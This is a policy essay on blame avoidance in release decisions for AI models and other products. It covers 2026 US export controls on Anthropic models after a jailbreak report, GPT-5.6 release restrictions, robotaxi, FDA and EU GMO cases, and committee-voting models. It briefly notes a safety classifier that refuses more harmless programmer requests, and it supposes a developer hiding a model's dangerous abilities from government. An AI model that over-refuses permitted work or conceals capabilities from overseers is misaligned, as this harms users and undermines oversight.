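The department's actions don't fit blame avoidance well. An official who feared blame would normally want other people to sign such a letter, but Lutnick signed this one. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISSI, elsewhere in the department. Perhaps the department had no time to collect more signatures on a Friday afternoon.

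Concern about security explains why officials acted but not why they singled out Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, said the government should expect models from OpenAI and Google to have similar capabilities. An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak did not unlock any of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Officials' views had also varied. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that Sacks had earlier said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and had welcomed its wide release.

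A different security concern better explains why officials chose export controls. The White House said a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos, and officials had threatened Anthropic with export controls over this a couple of weeks earlier. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* notes that China could have tried to copy the model. A source close to Anthropic said the company had already revoked the access without needing the threat. Even so, a ban on all foreigners was a strange remedy. Toner pointed out that it stopped allied governments from using the models for defence just when they were supposed to.

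Retaliation would explain why only Anthropic suffered, but there is some evidence against it. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, wrote on X that each passing day proved he had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection. Officials who wanted to hurt the company could have objected before the launch. The Pentagon also kept using Anthropic's best models, and a US official told the Financial Times that a patch might settle the matter. Even the Center for American Progress, which stresses Trump's history of retaliation, concedes that another administration might have done something similar.

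A wish for control is harder to rule out. Ball thought it was unclear whether the government wanted a fix for this jailbreak, a fix for all jailbreaks, or an apology and a feeling of domination. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough. These remarks describe the mood of the dispute but don't show that officials took the models down to gain power over the company.

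Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to sabotage Fable. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns about frontier models in general. The other companies that called officials remain unnamed. Some may have been Anthropic's competitors, which would show that companies can complain about a rival's release as well as about refusals of their own releases.

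### Who complained, and how the controls ended

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, so this refusal was visible, unlike the refusals that critics of drug regulators describe. The research firm Gartner said no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

Most of the complaints that followed concerned the reliability of American AI. Two days after the letter, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a reason not to rely too heavily on certain models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Anton Leicht, of the Carnegie Endowment, thought foreign companies might keep Chinese models as a backup. A Deutsche Bank strategist warned that anything more than a temporary disruption would be bad for US technology firms (Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*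 (2026)). By June 18 the complaints had reached Congress. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, questioned Lutnick about the consequences for the wider industry.

A White House spokesman responded in the same terms, saying that America was by far the leader in the global AI race. So within days the administration faced the accusation that it was making America less competitive, even though it had restricted only one company.

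These critics mainly objected that nobody could predict what the government would do next, and few of them said Fable was safe. At the July hearing, Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, worried about ad hoc enforcement, and her colleague Gregory Meeks complained that the administration made policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Officials can thus attract blame for how they refuse a model, even from people with no opinion on whether the refusal was correct.

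On June 26 Lutnick allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Users therefore bore some of the burden of the settlement, through small refusals that no official would have to defend.

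If the jailbreak was dangerous, the classifier is a good reason to end the ban, and officials seem to have been sincerely cautious. But according to Anthropic, researchers at CAISSI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that good, the 18 days did less for safety than for officials' ability to say they had acted. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting the testers' opinion this way, and the testers haven't published it.

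The terms of the settlement suit the control explanation better. Anthropic promised the government wider access to future models before release, staff to help test them, and a share of its computing power. DW reported that Lutnick's conditions, set out in a letter that Reuters saw, included proactively detecting and addressing security risks. He also wrote publicly that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Early access to future models doesn't fix a jailbreak in an existing one, though an official worried about security would want it too. Retaliation doesn't explain the settlement well, because the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic when the Commerce Department let its models return.

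### GPT-5.6 and the approval that nobody gave

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. He had not required agencies to agree before he acted against Anthropic less than two weeks earlier. Several agencies may notice dangers that one would miss, but their approval also protects whoever makes the final decision from blame.

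OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, and the government approved each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but said the process should not become the default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public release, which followed two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the talks with Lutnick and Bessent a "collaborative back and forth".

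The White House then denied approving anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that companies alone decide on releases.

Blame avoidance fits this denial better than it fits any other step in 2026. Officials could say that OpenAI had chosen to release GPT-5.6 if it did harm, and that OpenAI had chosen to wait if critics complained about the delay. But a simpler explanation is that admitting to granting permission would have contradicted the June order and perhaps given a company grounds to sue. The denial was also not entirely convincing, because a week later Kessler told the House that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary process.

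Retaliation doesn't easily explain the request to OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration. Industry pressure is also a poor explanation, because the company most affected disliked the request. Security concerns explain it quite well. A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, and this time officials treated a similar model in a broadly similar way.

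Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry about how developers will respond to this. The June controls began with a report from a company, and officials had no systematic way of finding such problems themselves. The two authors call this "governance by streetlight", because officials respond to what they happen to see and miss what developers hide. A developer that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model might now hesitate to tell the government. That would be bad for safety, but it would protect officials from blame, since they could hardly be accused of ignoring a warning they never received.

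### The secret framework and the testers

The June order gave the administration 60 days to design its testing framework, and the administration then kept the framework private despite a letter from several senators. In October, Conner asked, among other things, who had access to the framework and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Fear of blame doesn't clearly predict this secrecy. A published threshold would help an official defend a refusal when a company complained, but critics can't show that an official broke an unpublished rule. Security could justify keeping the tests classified, since attackers might learn from them, but it is a poor reason for hiding the outline of the procedure. Control is a better explanation, because officials are free to vary a standard they don't publish. The Center for American Progress fears that the president could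 secretly give a favoured company, or even his own party, earlier access to new models, but it has no evidence that he has done so.

The unit that tests the models has been in disarray. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the unit's parent institute has been standing in. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The unit also stopped publishing safety reports on particular models, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. These details come from a November 8 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

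Two former officials cited in the same report said the government had recently asked the unit's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the unit might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

Ending the public reports could protect officials. If they clear a model despite a flaw that CAISSI found, no outsider can cite the test results at a hearing. But the new reporting line exposes them to blame. Politicians who want to avoid blame for a difficult technical judgement usually keep the experts at a distance, so that they can say they followed independent advice. If a model that CAISSI tested does serious harm, the White House will now find it harder to deny involvement in the tests. A wish for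 control explains the new reporting line more easily than fear of blame does. Simple pressure from industry doesn't explain the unit's weakness well either, since OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the unit more money and support.

### Robotaxis, an election and a registry

Other governments' decisions offer a rough check on whether the American pattern is peculiar to one administration.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether driverless cars are safe enough for public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether companies may charge passengers to ride in them. On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo run paid driverless taxis across San Francisco at all hours. The city's fire chief had warned that the cars got in the way of emergency crews, and one of the three commissioners who voted yes had been a lawyer for Cruise.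 On October 2, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

The department had also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which would have been a good reason to suspend the company even without public attention, and it left Waymo's permits alone. So the suspension may have been more than a reaction to a visible victim, although officials do seem to have approved too readily beforehand. Most of the blame seems to have fallen on Cruise, whose chief executive resigned that November, rather than on the commissioners who had set aside the fire chief's warnings.

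Three years later, California acted without waiting for an injury. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure, according to Fortune. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, so the restriction dealt with the known problem with fairly little disruption. Officials could have chosen it because they had learned from Cruise's accident or because they feared similar headlines.

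India's officials retreated much faster. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told platforms in an advisory to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users untested or unreliable AI models. About a week earlier, Google's Gemini had answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister had said the answer broke Indian law. A general election was weeks away. Start-up founders and investors protested that the rule would cripple Indian AI companies. The minister soon said the rule was not meant for start-ups, and on March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked for warning labels instead of requiring permission.

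Embarrassment before an election explains the first advisory at least as well as fear of a dangerous model does. People who complained about lost competitiveness could see exactly what they stood to lose, and the ministry withdrew the rule within two weeks. Withdrawing it was easier because the rule was vague and its legal force doubtful, so the ministry gave up little.

China is an example of a country where officials who don't face voters decide on AI releases. Under generative AI rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment deals largely with what the chatbot says, including about politics. Officials have to fear their superiors if they register a chatbot that insults the Communist Party, but also if they hold up an industry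 that the leadership wants to succeed. The authorities softened their first draft of the rules, which had required training data to be true and accurate. The first large chatbots opened to the public within about two weeks of the rules taking effect, and by the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services.

Chinese officials approved many products under a strict-sounding law. This could be because their superiors punish political mistakes but also want growth, or because developers make their chatbots so cautious before applying that officials have little reason to refuse them. The registry doesn't list failed applications, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

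### Which blame weighed more

Neither kind of blame consistently determined what officials did. They tended to favour release when the danger was general, as in Washington in late May and San Francisco in August 2023. They restricted a particular product within days or weeks when somebody reported a problem with it or it injured somebody. In Washington and India, they then relaxed the restriction within three weeks, amid complaints from companies or investors.

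In the cut-off formula, *A* seems to have been small until there was a specific warning or victim and then to have risen sharply, while *R* grew with each day a restriction lasted. Officials facing this pattern would be lenient before the first incident and strict just after it. They would also be vulnerable to anyone who could produce an alarming report on a rival's model.

Sincere caution could have produced the same pattern, since officials' view of the danger would also have changed with each report and repair. What officials said about their decisions is better evidence of blame avoidance, especially their insistence that nobody had approved GPT-5.6. But officials who describe a decision in a way that avoids blame may still have made it for good reasons.

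The cases are also too few and too similar to settle much. Most of the American decisions involve the same handful of people, and each one influenced the next, so they hardly count as separate observations. Reporters cover interventions far more than uneventful launches. Several frontier models were released in the spring of 2026 without any public sign that officials had tried to stop them, and a fair count would include them all. None of the American decisions led to a disaster that investigators traced to a model officials had cleared, so none of these officials has yet faced the kind of blame they should fear most.

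## When a committee decides

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models on its own, but Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to approve GPT-5.6. Both procedures let a single agency stop a release. The government could instead have let any one agency clear a model, or decided by majority vote.

When a committee decides, the voting rule affects which mistakes it makes, even if none of the reviewers fears blame. Sharing the decision also changes what each reviewer personally risks by voting yes or no, which may change how they vote.

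### Which mistakes get through

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows how an organisation's errors depend on its members' errors and its decision rule. Suppose reviewers err independently, each passing 90% of good models and 20% of harmful ones.

| Rule | Good models that pass | Harmful models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 81% | 4% |
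| Two reviewers, either can approve | 99% | 36% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 97% | 10% |
| Five reviewers, majority vote | 99% | 6% |

Requiring both reviewers to approve a model sharply reduces false approvals but raises false refusals from 10% of good models to 19%. Letting either reviewer approve has the opposite effect. Larger panels that vote by majority make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but they take up more experts' time, which is limited in a testing unit as small as CAISSI.

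The best rule depends on how many models are harmful and how the harm from a bad release compares with the benefit of a good one. Suppose a harmful release hurts the public nine times as much as a good one helps. If one model in ten is harmful, the two reviewers should have to agree, but if only one in twenty is, the public does slightly better when either can approve. Sah and Stiglitz also show that a bigger committee should require more yes votes, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added.

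A hierarchy can reach the same decisions as a unanimous committee with less work, because the senior official reads only the files that a junior official has approved. The FDA's commissioner did roughly this in the 1960s.

All these figures assume that reviewers err independently. If two agencies rely on the same tests and the tests miss a danger, both agencies will miss it. Two reviewers who always err together would let through 20% of harmful models even if both had to approve, the same as one reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz also assume that a reviewer's error rates stay the same under every rule, though they acknowledge that this isn't true in general. Blame is one reason to expect error rates to change with the rule.

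### A penalty for voting yes

Posicor, a drug for high blood pressure, led to more than 140 deaths. An FDA advisory committee had backed it. Newspaper articles, one of which won a Pulitzer Prize, singled out the members who had voted yes, even though the committee as a whole had made the mistake.

Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014), in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, built a model around this kind of exposure. Members vote at the same time, and the committee approves the product if enough of them vote yes. The payoffs are as follows:

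- If the committee rejects the product, every member gets zero.
- If it approves a beneficial product, every member gains *W*.
- If it approves a harmful product, every member loses *C*, and those who voted yes lose a further *K*.

*W* and *C* reflect the members' shared concern for making the right decision. *K* is the disesteem penalty, which a member personally bears for having voted for a product that later did harm.

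A yes vote does some good only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the outcome given how everyone else voted. But it exposes the member to *K* whenever the committee approves a harmful product, whether or not the vote was needed. A member therefore votes yes only when

*W* × P(pivotal and beneficial) − *C* × P(pivotal and harmful) ≥ *K* × P(approved and harmful),

where P stands for the probability of each event, supposing that the member votes yes.

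Suppose *W* and *C* are both 10, *K* is 1, and a frontier model has a 5% chance of being harmful. An official who decides alone expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 11 = 8.95 from approving it and nothing from refusing, so the official approves.

The same official now sits on a committee whose other members seem almost certain to approve the model. Voting yes adds an expected penalty of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. It brings a benefit of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, but only if the vote is pivotal. The official therefore votes no once the chance of being pivotal falls below 0.05 / 9, or about 0.56%. Under majority rule, if each of the others votes yes with 90% probability, that chance is about 1.5% on a committee of seven and 0.46% on a committee of nine. The official would vote yes on the smaller committee and no on the larger one.

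This is a form of free riding. The official wants the committee to approve the model but would prefer to leave the risk to colleagues. (The example keeps the risk of harm at 5% throughout. In reality, a pivotal vote means that about half the other experts voted no, which ought to worry the official too.)

The model can't pass if every member free rides, so in equilibrium each of them votes yes only some of the time. As the committee grows, the chance that any one vote decides the outcome shrinks towards zero, however the members behave. But the penalty remains a threat as long as the committee might approve something harmful, so members are willing to vote yes only if approval becomes very unlikely. Midjord and colleagues prove that a large enough committee rejects the product almost surely, however small *K* is.

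Their proof requires that the experts' combined knowledge can be wrong. They call this knowledge the state of the art and define it as the verdict an ideal computer would reach from all the available evidence. They treat each expert's opinion as an imperfect copy of that verdict. If pooling enough opinions always revealed the truth, a large committee would almost never approve a harmful product. A small penalty would then do no damage, because the chance of incurring it would shrink as fast as the chance that one expert's vote decides the outcome. But if there is even a tiny chance that the whole field is mistaken, a small penalty does do damage.

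Reviewers of a frontier model can all make the same mistake because they rely on the same test results. If the tests fail to detect a dangerous ability, a hundred reviewers will be as mistaken as one.

### How large is large enough?

In the example above, a committee that decides by majority vote would need more than 80,000 members before it rejected the AI model more often than not. This result comes from solving the mathematical model on the assumption that all members have seen the same evidence, put the risk at 5% and vote yes with the same probability. Under the same assumptions, a committee of nine still approves the AI model 99.9% of the time, and a committee of 101 approves it 99% of the time.

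A large penalty starts to matter in much smaller committees. With *K* at 100, an official deciding alone would still approve the AI model, for an expected gain of 4. A committee of three would approve it 67% of the time, a committee of nine 29% and a committee of fifteen 15%. So the mathematical model predicts strong overcaution in committees of ordinary size if members dread personal blame far more than they care about the result (here *K* is ten times *C*). That is plausible for somebody whose career is at stake, but nobody has measured it for AI officials.

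A unanimity rule can remove the problem. If all nine votes are necessary, a single no vote would block the model, so no member can leave the risk to the others. Members who have shared their evidence and agree that the gain is worth the risk can then all vote yes, even with *K* at 100. Unanimity would therefore approve a model that a majority vote would probably reject, even though it looks like the stricter rule.

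Requiring a unanimous vote works only if members first pool what they know. If nine reviewers each approved 90% of good AI models and made their mistakes independently, only 39% of good models would get all nine votes. One member with unusual preferences could also block every approval. In the theoretical model, pooling evidence without changing the voting rule doesn't help, because members who fully agree about the evidence still prefer that somebody else vote yes.

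The model simplifies by assuming that members in the same position behave the same way. In practice, a chair who could line up exactly five yes votes on a committee of nine would avoid the problem, because each of the five would know that their vote was needed. The proof also requires that if the penalty shrinks as the committee grows, it does so more slowly than one over the square root of the number of members. If the public divided a fixed amount of blame equally among the members, each member's share would shrink faster than that, and the result would no longer be guaranteed.

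The 2014 model also attaches no penalty to a no vote. *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs* (Midjord, Rodríguez and Valasek, 2017) adds one for members who vote against a product that proves beneficial. With both penalties, and experts who can be collectively wrong, a large committee may approve or reject too often, depending on which penalty is larger. This version suits frontier AI models better, because a developer will remember who voted against its model.

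Penalising both kinds of wrong vote equally creates another problem, because it can encourage members to vote against their own evidence. *When Voters Like to be Right* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2021) models a committee whose members care about its decision and also get a small personal reward for having voted correctly. Suppose everyone knows that four AI models in five are safe, and that each member's own tests point to the right answer three times in four. A member whose tests suggest danger should still put the probability that the model is safe at 4/7, or about 57%. A yes vote is therefore more likely to look right than a no vote, whatever the member's tests found.

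For this reason, everyone on a large committee votes yes, and the warnings some members have found never affect the outcome. If they had all started out believing that most models were dangerous, they would all have voted no. With reasonable numbers, a committee of fewer than thirty can ignore its members' information completely. Holding each member accountable for being right can thus make a committee follow common opinion, whether that opinion favors approval or rejection. *Robust Information Aggregation Through Voting*, by the same three authors, concludes that to draw out members' information reliably, rewards for correct votes have to depend on both what the committee decides and whether its decision was right. It is hard to see how newspapers or legislators could assign blame that precisely.

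### The evidence from FDA committees

To see whether larger committees are more cautious, Midjord and colleagues collected votes from 174 meetings of FDA advisory committees between January 2008 and August 2013. The number of voters ranged from 3 to 26 and averaged 13. The share of members who voted to approve was about 1.3 percentage points lower for each additional member. If the relationship were causal, going from the smallest committee to the largest would lower that share by about 30 points.

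This is weak evidence. The relationship narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08), and committee size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in votes. FDA committees also differ in both the number of permanent members they have and the products they review. In a comparison of meetings of the same committee, the estimate fell to 0.9 points and the p-value rose to 0.29, so chance could easily explain it.

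The FDA also invites temporary members to particular meetings, and on average they cast 60% of the votes. If it invites more of them when a drug is controversial, larger committees will be more likely to vote no because their cases are harder. The study found no sign that a higher proportion of invited members was associated with fewer yes votes, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

Even a causal effect of this size would be far from the theoretical extreme. Of the 161 applications with a final FDA decision, the committees had supported 117, or 73%. The committees only give advice, so some of the blame for a bad drug falls on the agency. Members might be more cautious if their votes were binding.

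In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) studied what FDA advisory committees do before they vote. They used machine learning on the transcripts of all meetings from 2007 to 2020 to estimate whether each presenter's statements and answers pointed towards approval or rejection. They then fitted a model in which members keep asking questions until enough of them want to stop, and then vote.

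By their estimates, cutting discussion time would usually make the recommendations much less accurate. Members learn a lot from questioning the company and the FDA's specialists that they would not learn from the documents alone. Most committees behave as if everyone must agree to end the discussion, so a dissenter is hard to silence. The equivalent for an AI panel would be to give every reviewer the right to question the developer and the testers until satisfied.

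Canen and Iaryczower estimate that seven of the fifteen committees have more than an 80% chance of eventually making the correct recommendation, while four have less than a 50% chance. Each of those four does very well with either good products or bad ones, and badly with the other kind. Their weakness comes almost entirely from how their members weigh approving a bad product against rejecting a good one, rather than from poor information.

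Fear of blame could be one reason for those weights, but the study can't isolate it. In the model, members care only about what the committee decides, so a member who dreads having voted yes looks the same as one who sincerely thinks a bad approval is the worse mistake. "Correct" also means correct according to the estimated model, not according to what later happened to patients. Still, the result suggests more testing alone won't correct a committee that already leans one way. Canen and Iaryczower found no single change in membership or in the rule for ending discussion that improved every committee.

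The FDA fully follows its committees' advice 84% of the time and partly follows it another 10%. An official who overrules the advice gives up the chance to share the blame with outside experts if something goes wrong.

### When sharing makes people bolder

Laboratory experiments on group decisions often find the opposite of caution. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, gave 252 people, mostly students, a choice between saving a mouse and receiving €10. (The mice were healthy animals that laboratories had no use for and would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved some of them. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

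When participants decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and all eight of the group's mice died if any member took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of participants took the money, even though a participant who turned out to be the only one in the group to take it would have killed eight mice instead of one.

Every mouse in the groups died, mostly because a group's mice survived only if all eight members chose to spare them. If people had behaved as they did alone, that would have happened less than 1% of the time. People also behaved differently in groups, where 58.6% took the money, compared with 46.0% alone. Those who thought their own choice was less likely to matter were more likely to take it.

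A second experiment replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or let €15 go to the charity, and 39.7% of those who decided alone kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the donation for the whole group, 58.3% did. When the exercise was repeated, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone. Group members had overestimated how much their choices mattered the first time and were partly correcting the mistake.

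When participants instead decided one after another and could see the earlier choices, 72.1% kept the money. Almost everyone kept it once somebody else had cancelled the donation. An official who knows that another country has released an equivalent AI model is in a similar position, except that refusing approval may still prevent some of the harm.

To excuse themselves, some participants might have said that their choice didn't matter. To check, Falk and colleagues asked for predictions of the groups' behaviour from 87 outsiders, whose estimates were about the same as the participants', so excuses probably don't explain much. A minority ignored the odds of being pivotal. In both experiments, about 18% of those who were certain that they weren't pivotal still refused the money.

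Participants in the mouse experiment collected their payments in sealed envelopes, so nobody could blame them by name. The experiments therefore show that sharing a decision weakens people's sense of responsibility, not that it helps them escape punishment.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied punishment directly in *Shifting the Blame*. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each person, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the two receivers. The first player could also hand the choice to the second player, who could not refuse it. In some versions, one of the receivers could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

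When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair division, the receivers mostly punished the second player and hardly punished the first. First players seem to have expected this. They delegated about three times as often when the receivers could punish as when they couldn't, although the division of points was the same in both versions.

The pattern held when Bartling and Fischbacher had people play ten rounds with changing partners. Receivers did not become harsher towards players who delegated, and delegation became more common. In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a die roll, which produced the unfair outcome 40% of the time. Using the die also shifted some of the punishment away from the first player, but less than delegating to a person did. An official who relies on a fixed test threshold might therefore escape less blame than one who lets an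 auditor decide.

People may even blame someone who had no real power. In an experiment by Oexl and Grossman (2013), an intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, yet participants punished the intermediary more than when the first player chose an unfair outcome directly. First players who acted selfishly through the intermediary were punished less and earned more. These results are discouraging for anyone asked to audit a model without the power to stop its release.

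These experiments last about an hour, involve small sums and leave no doubt about who did what. In government, the person who delegates usually remains legally responsible, and reporters have months to find out who made the appointment. Bach and Wegrich found that blame shifting becomes less effective as a scandal unfolds, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect outside the laboratory.

### Caution or boldness?

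The model of overcautious committees and the mouse experiment have the same mechanism. When a decision is divided among several people, each vote is less likely to change the outcome, so people give more weight to what the vote does for them personally. Committee members in the model become more cautious because they risk a penalty for voting yes, while participants in the experiment became more willing to have a mouse killed because they received €10 for agreeing.

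The same arithmetic can also produce leniency. Suppose a committee member still has *W* and *C* at 10, but the AI model now has a 60% chance of being harmful, so approving it would bring an expected loss of 2. The member fears no blame for voting yes, but expects the developer to hold a grudge against anyone who votes no, at a personal loss of 0.05. Deciding alone, the member would refuse the model, since 2 is far more than 0.05. On a committee, the member would vote yes if the chance of being pivotal were below 0.05 / 2, or 2.5%.

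An expert panel that publishes its members' votes would probably lean towards caution if reporters looked up the yes votes after every disaster but nobody looked up the no votes after a refusal. The same panel could lean towards approval if its members hoped to work for the developers they were judging, as Leaver's officials might. A secret ballot would weaken both pressures because neither reporters nor developers could tell how each member had voted.

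The number of approvals required also matters. If any one of several agencies can clear a model, each may think its own refusal would achieve nothing, as participants did in the mouse experiment. A developer could also apply to the most lenient agency first. If every agency must agree, none can assume that another agency will approve the model in its place, but the developer can easily find out which one is holding it up. A majority vote gives the most cover to members who want a model approved without voting for it. EU governments voting on genetically modified crops can also abstain.

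An official who delegates the decision becomes bolder, because somebody else will take most of the blame. How this affects the model's release depends on who that person is. An independent auditor who expects to be blamed for a disaster may refuse more models than the official would have. An auditor whom the developer hires and can fire has a reason to approve models, and the official can still point to the auditor's signature if one does harm.

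## How EU governments vote on genetically modified crops

An EU government that doesn't want to answer for a genetically modified crop can abstain when the member states vote on it. If enough governments abstain, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has to decide instead. This has happened with nearly every such crop since 2003, and the Commission has usually authorised the crop.

### The procedure

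A company that wants to sell a genetically modified crop in the EU applies through a national authority. The application then goes through five steps:

1. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses whether the crop is safe for people, animals and the environment. It doesn't weigh the crop's benefits.
2. If EFSA's opinion is favourable, the Commission drafts a decision to authorise the crop.
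3. A standing committee of national officials votes on the draft. A qualified majority is at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), provided they also have at least 65% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority votes for the draft, the Commission must authorise the crop. If a qualified majority votes against it, the Commission can't. Any other result is called "no opinion".
4. After a no opinion, the Commission can take the draft to an appeal committee, where more senior national representatives, usually ambassadors, vote under the same rules.
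5. If the appeal committee gives no opinion either, the Commission may authorise the crop itself.

The Commission has less freedom at the last step than the word "may" implies. Until 2011 it had to adopt its draft after a deadlock. It can now refuse or amend the draft, but a company still has a right to a decision within a reasonable time, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Under the older rules, the EU's General Court found that the Commission had failed to act when it stopped pursuing an application after a deadlock. The Commission could still refuse the crop, but would have to explain why it was going against EFSA's favourable opinion.

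These rules still apply. On April 27, 2026, the standing committee gave no opinion on renewing the authorisation of NK603 × T25 maize, and the appeal committee gave none on June 2, according to a European Parliament resolution (2026). The Commission renewed the authorisation on June 29.

### What an abstention does

Suppose 12 of the 27 states vote for a crop, 8 vote against and 7 abstain. The 12 in favour make up 44% of the states, short of the 55% needed to pass the draft. The 8 against make up only 30%, so the governments haven't rejected it either, and the Commission decides.

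If only the votes cast counted, 12 out of 20 would be 60%, enough to pass the first test. The draft would also have to pass the population test. If the 12 supporting states had 40% of the EU's population and the 8 opposing states had 15%, the supporters would have 40 / 55, or 73%, of the population of the states that voted, and the draft would pass. If the supporters had 30% and the opponents 25%, the supporters' share would be 30 / 55, or 55%. The draft would fail the population test, and the Commission would still have to decide.

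Under the EU's voting rules, an abstention makes both approval and rejection harder. A government that abstains can tell opponents of the crop that it didn't vote to approve it, and tell farmers that it didn't vote to reject it.

### The voting record

*EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015) reports votes held between December 2003 and February 2015. The standing committee reached a qualified majority in one of 61 votes. Governments reached a qualified majority in none of the 57 votes at the higher level (the Council of ministers and later the appeal committee).

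Little has changed since. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists ten decisions on genetically modified food and feed that the Commission adopted in 2024. Governments had voted twice on each decision, and both votes had ended in no opinion. The Commission adopted the decisions two to four and a half months after the first vote.

The voting rule alone can't explain these deadlocks. In 2024 the EU's committee on human medicines, which uses the same majority, gave 415 positive opinions and never failed to reach an opinion. It voted in writing, which means that a state that neither objected nor explicitly abstained counted as agreeing. But governments could still object or abstain, and too few did so to block any medicine.

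Smart and colleagues also tested what predicts a vote in favour. A statistical model based only on which country was voting scored 0.44 on a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1. Adding the type of crop, its modified trait, its intended use, the developer's home region and the year raised the score only to 0.47. So governments seem to vote based on their view of genetically modified crops in general and pay little attention to the particular crop, though they were somewhat less willing to approve oilseed rape and more willing to approve a carnation with altered petals. Support grew slowly over time.

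Austria and Croatia voted against every crop at the higher level, and the Netherlands voted for every one. The six states that voted against at least 80% of the time in the standing committee were mostly small, with about 7% of the EU's people by the study's population figures. The eight states that voted in favour at least 80% of the time had about 34%. Italy, France, Bulgaria and Ireland, which abstained at least 40% of the time, had another 27%. Even if all four had always voted yes, the eight supporters would have needed another fairly populous state to reach 65% of the population. Britain, one of the eight, has since left the EU.

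### Honest disagreement or fear of blame?

Much of the deadlock comes from disagreement between governments. Mühlböck and Tosun (2018), in *Responsiveness to Different National Interests*, studied how ministers voted on genetically modified crops in the Council. According to Smart and colleagues, who drew on an earlier version of the study, votes depended on how much the public feared such crops, how many people worked in agriculture, how much of the country's farming was organic, and the political family of the minister who cast the vote. One would expect all four factors to matter if governments simply wanted different policies.

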